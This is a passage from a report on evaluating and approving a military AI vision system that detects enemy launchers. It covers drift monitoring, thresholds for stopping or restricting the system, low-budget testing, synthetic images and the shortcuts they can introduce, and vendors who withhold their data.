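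The sample-size rules don't apply to the opposing team's passes, because the team deliberately chooses hard cases. A program manager can use its results to find weaknesses, but not to predict how often an enemy would exploit them.

The manager approves the software for daytime use in the tested conditions, with an analyst confirming every launcher alert. It remains unapproved for use at night or in snow because nobody tested it in those conditions. The written limits also include a warning for operators about the sheets.

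Approval should lapse unless someone keeps checking the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, calls for new checks periodically or after particular events. For this program, those events include a new model version, camera or region, and new enemy vehicles or camouflage.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing recent inputs with the training data to detect drift, a change in operating conditions that lowers accuracy. Recording those inputs may require extra equipment, which the contract has to provide for. Analysts can also check a random sample of the system's answers each month, with extra samples from unfamiliar places. Fifty-nine independent answers without an error would again support 95 percent accuracy, but only for that month's mix of pictures.

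### Rules for stopping, restricting and continuing

No official standard sets these thresholds. They suit a program in which a wrong answer could contribute to a strike. A system that sorts supply photographs could have looser ones.

| Step | Stop | Restrict or repair | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract | Vendor refuses any sealed test | Vendor withholds some records | Vendor agrees to both |
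| 2. Records | They predict labels as well as the vendor's model does | They predict labels clearly better than guessing | They predict labels no better than guessing |
| 3. Held-out sites | Accuracy is close to guessing at most sites | One vehicle or site does much worse than the control | Accuracy matches the control |
| 4. Changed pictures | New ground changes most answers | New ground changes more answers than the control | New ground changes no more answers than the control |
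| 5 and 6. Crossed test | Failures in several planned areas | Failures in one area, with a workable safeguard | Every group passes |
| 7. Confidence | Answers shown are below the minimum in a planned area | Many declined answers, or unknown vehicles named as targets | Answers shown are reliable and most unknowns are declined |
| 8. Field trial | Operators do worse with the software | Opposing team finds a repeatable trick | Operators do better and no trick works reliably |

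A program manager can reject a system based on the results of steps 2 to 4, but can't approve it on those results alone, because these steps reuse the vendor's pictures. Only results from the new pictures and trials in steps 5 to 8 can justify fielding it.

### If money is short

Counting the labels at each site is the easiest useful step. In this program, it would have exposed the main problem before the first test flight.

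The full crossed test takes 1,200 passes, or 30 flying days at 40 passes a day. The evaluator can save time by testing the groups that look weakest first and stopping each group at its sixth error, when it has already failed. A group with a true accuracy of 66 percent would then take about 18 passes on average (6 ÷ 0.34) instead of 50.

Software can reduce the number of model runs needed to test artificial changes such as blur and brightness. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy under one or two changes at a time and trained a second model to predict the results for three or four. If two changes act independently and a model keeps 90 percent of its accuracy under one and 80 percent under the other, it should keep 72 percent under both. The second model learns where this multiplication fails. Across five tasks, the error in predicted overall robustness was below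 7 percent, with 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs. But a low average error can hide a large error on one combination, and the method doesn't reduce the number of test flights needed.

### If pictures of enemy equipment are scarce

The cheapest useful test is to photograph ordinary trucks in the places where the launcher pictures were taken, then run the model on the photographs. This requires no enemy equipment and shows whether the model labels any vehicle in those places a launcher. It can't show whether the model would recognize a launcher elsewhere.

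The evaluator should keep some of the rare enemy pictures out of training, even though the vendor will want to train on all of them. If the model identified 14 independent held-out pictures without an error, that would be evidence that it is at least 80 percent accurate, because a model with 80 percent accuracy would get all 14 right only 4.4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴). The result would apply only to conditions like those in the pictures, but it is much better than having no test on the real target.

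### If the vendor offers synthetic pictures

Computer-generated images can fill gaps in a dataset with scenes that nobody can photograph, such as an enemy launcher in a particular forest. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a model trained on these images will work in the field only if the images share the relevant correlations with real data. Usually nobody knows in advance which correlations the model will use.

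The cheapest useful step is to recreate about 100 real test pictures by computer and compare the model's answers on each real picture and its generated copy. If the answers often differ, the generated pictures are a poor substitute for real ones. If they agree, the evaluator can use similar pictures to search for failures and then confirm the important ones with real flights. The evaluator shouldn't approve the model for a condition based on generated pictures alone, because the simulation may lack whatever would confuse the model in a real forest.

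Synthetic training pictures can also create a new shortcut. If every launcher in a forest is computer-generated and every truck there is real, the model can learn to recognize generated pictures instead of the launchers. *Invisible Shortcuts* links some vision models' strong ability to detect generated images to their sensitivity to traces left by cameras and image processing. The vendor should therefore generate both vehicles on every background.

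### If the vendor keeps its data secret

The easiest useful step is to ask for the table of labels by site, which contains no pictures and reveals little about the model. The vendor can also run the held-out-site test itself and report the results for each vehicle. Coverage measures need only descriptions of the data, and Cody and colleagues point out that these measures suit buyers who have no rights to the model.

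The Department of Defense guidebook suggests it may be worth asking for bids at different levels of data sharing, so the manager can see how sharing affects the price. If a vendor refuses to share even the table, the manager can still carry out steps 5 to 8, which require only the system's answers. But the manager should then test all 24 conditions instead of 12, since nobody outside the company knows which ones the training data lack, and add the cost of the extra flights to that vendor's bid.
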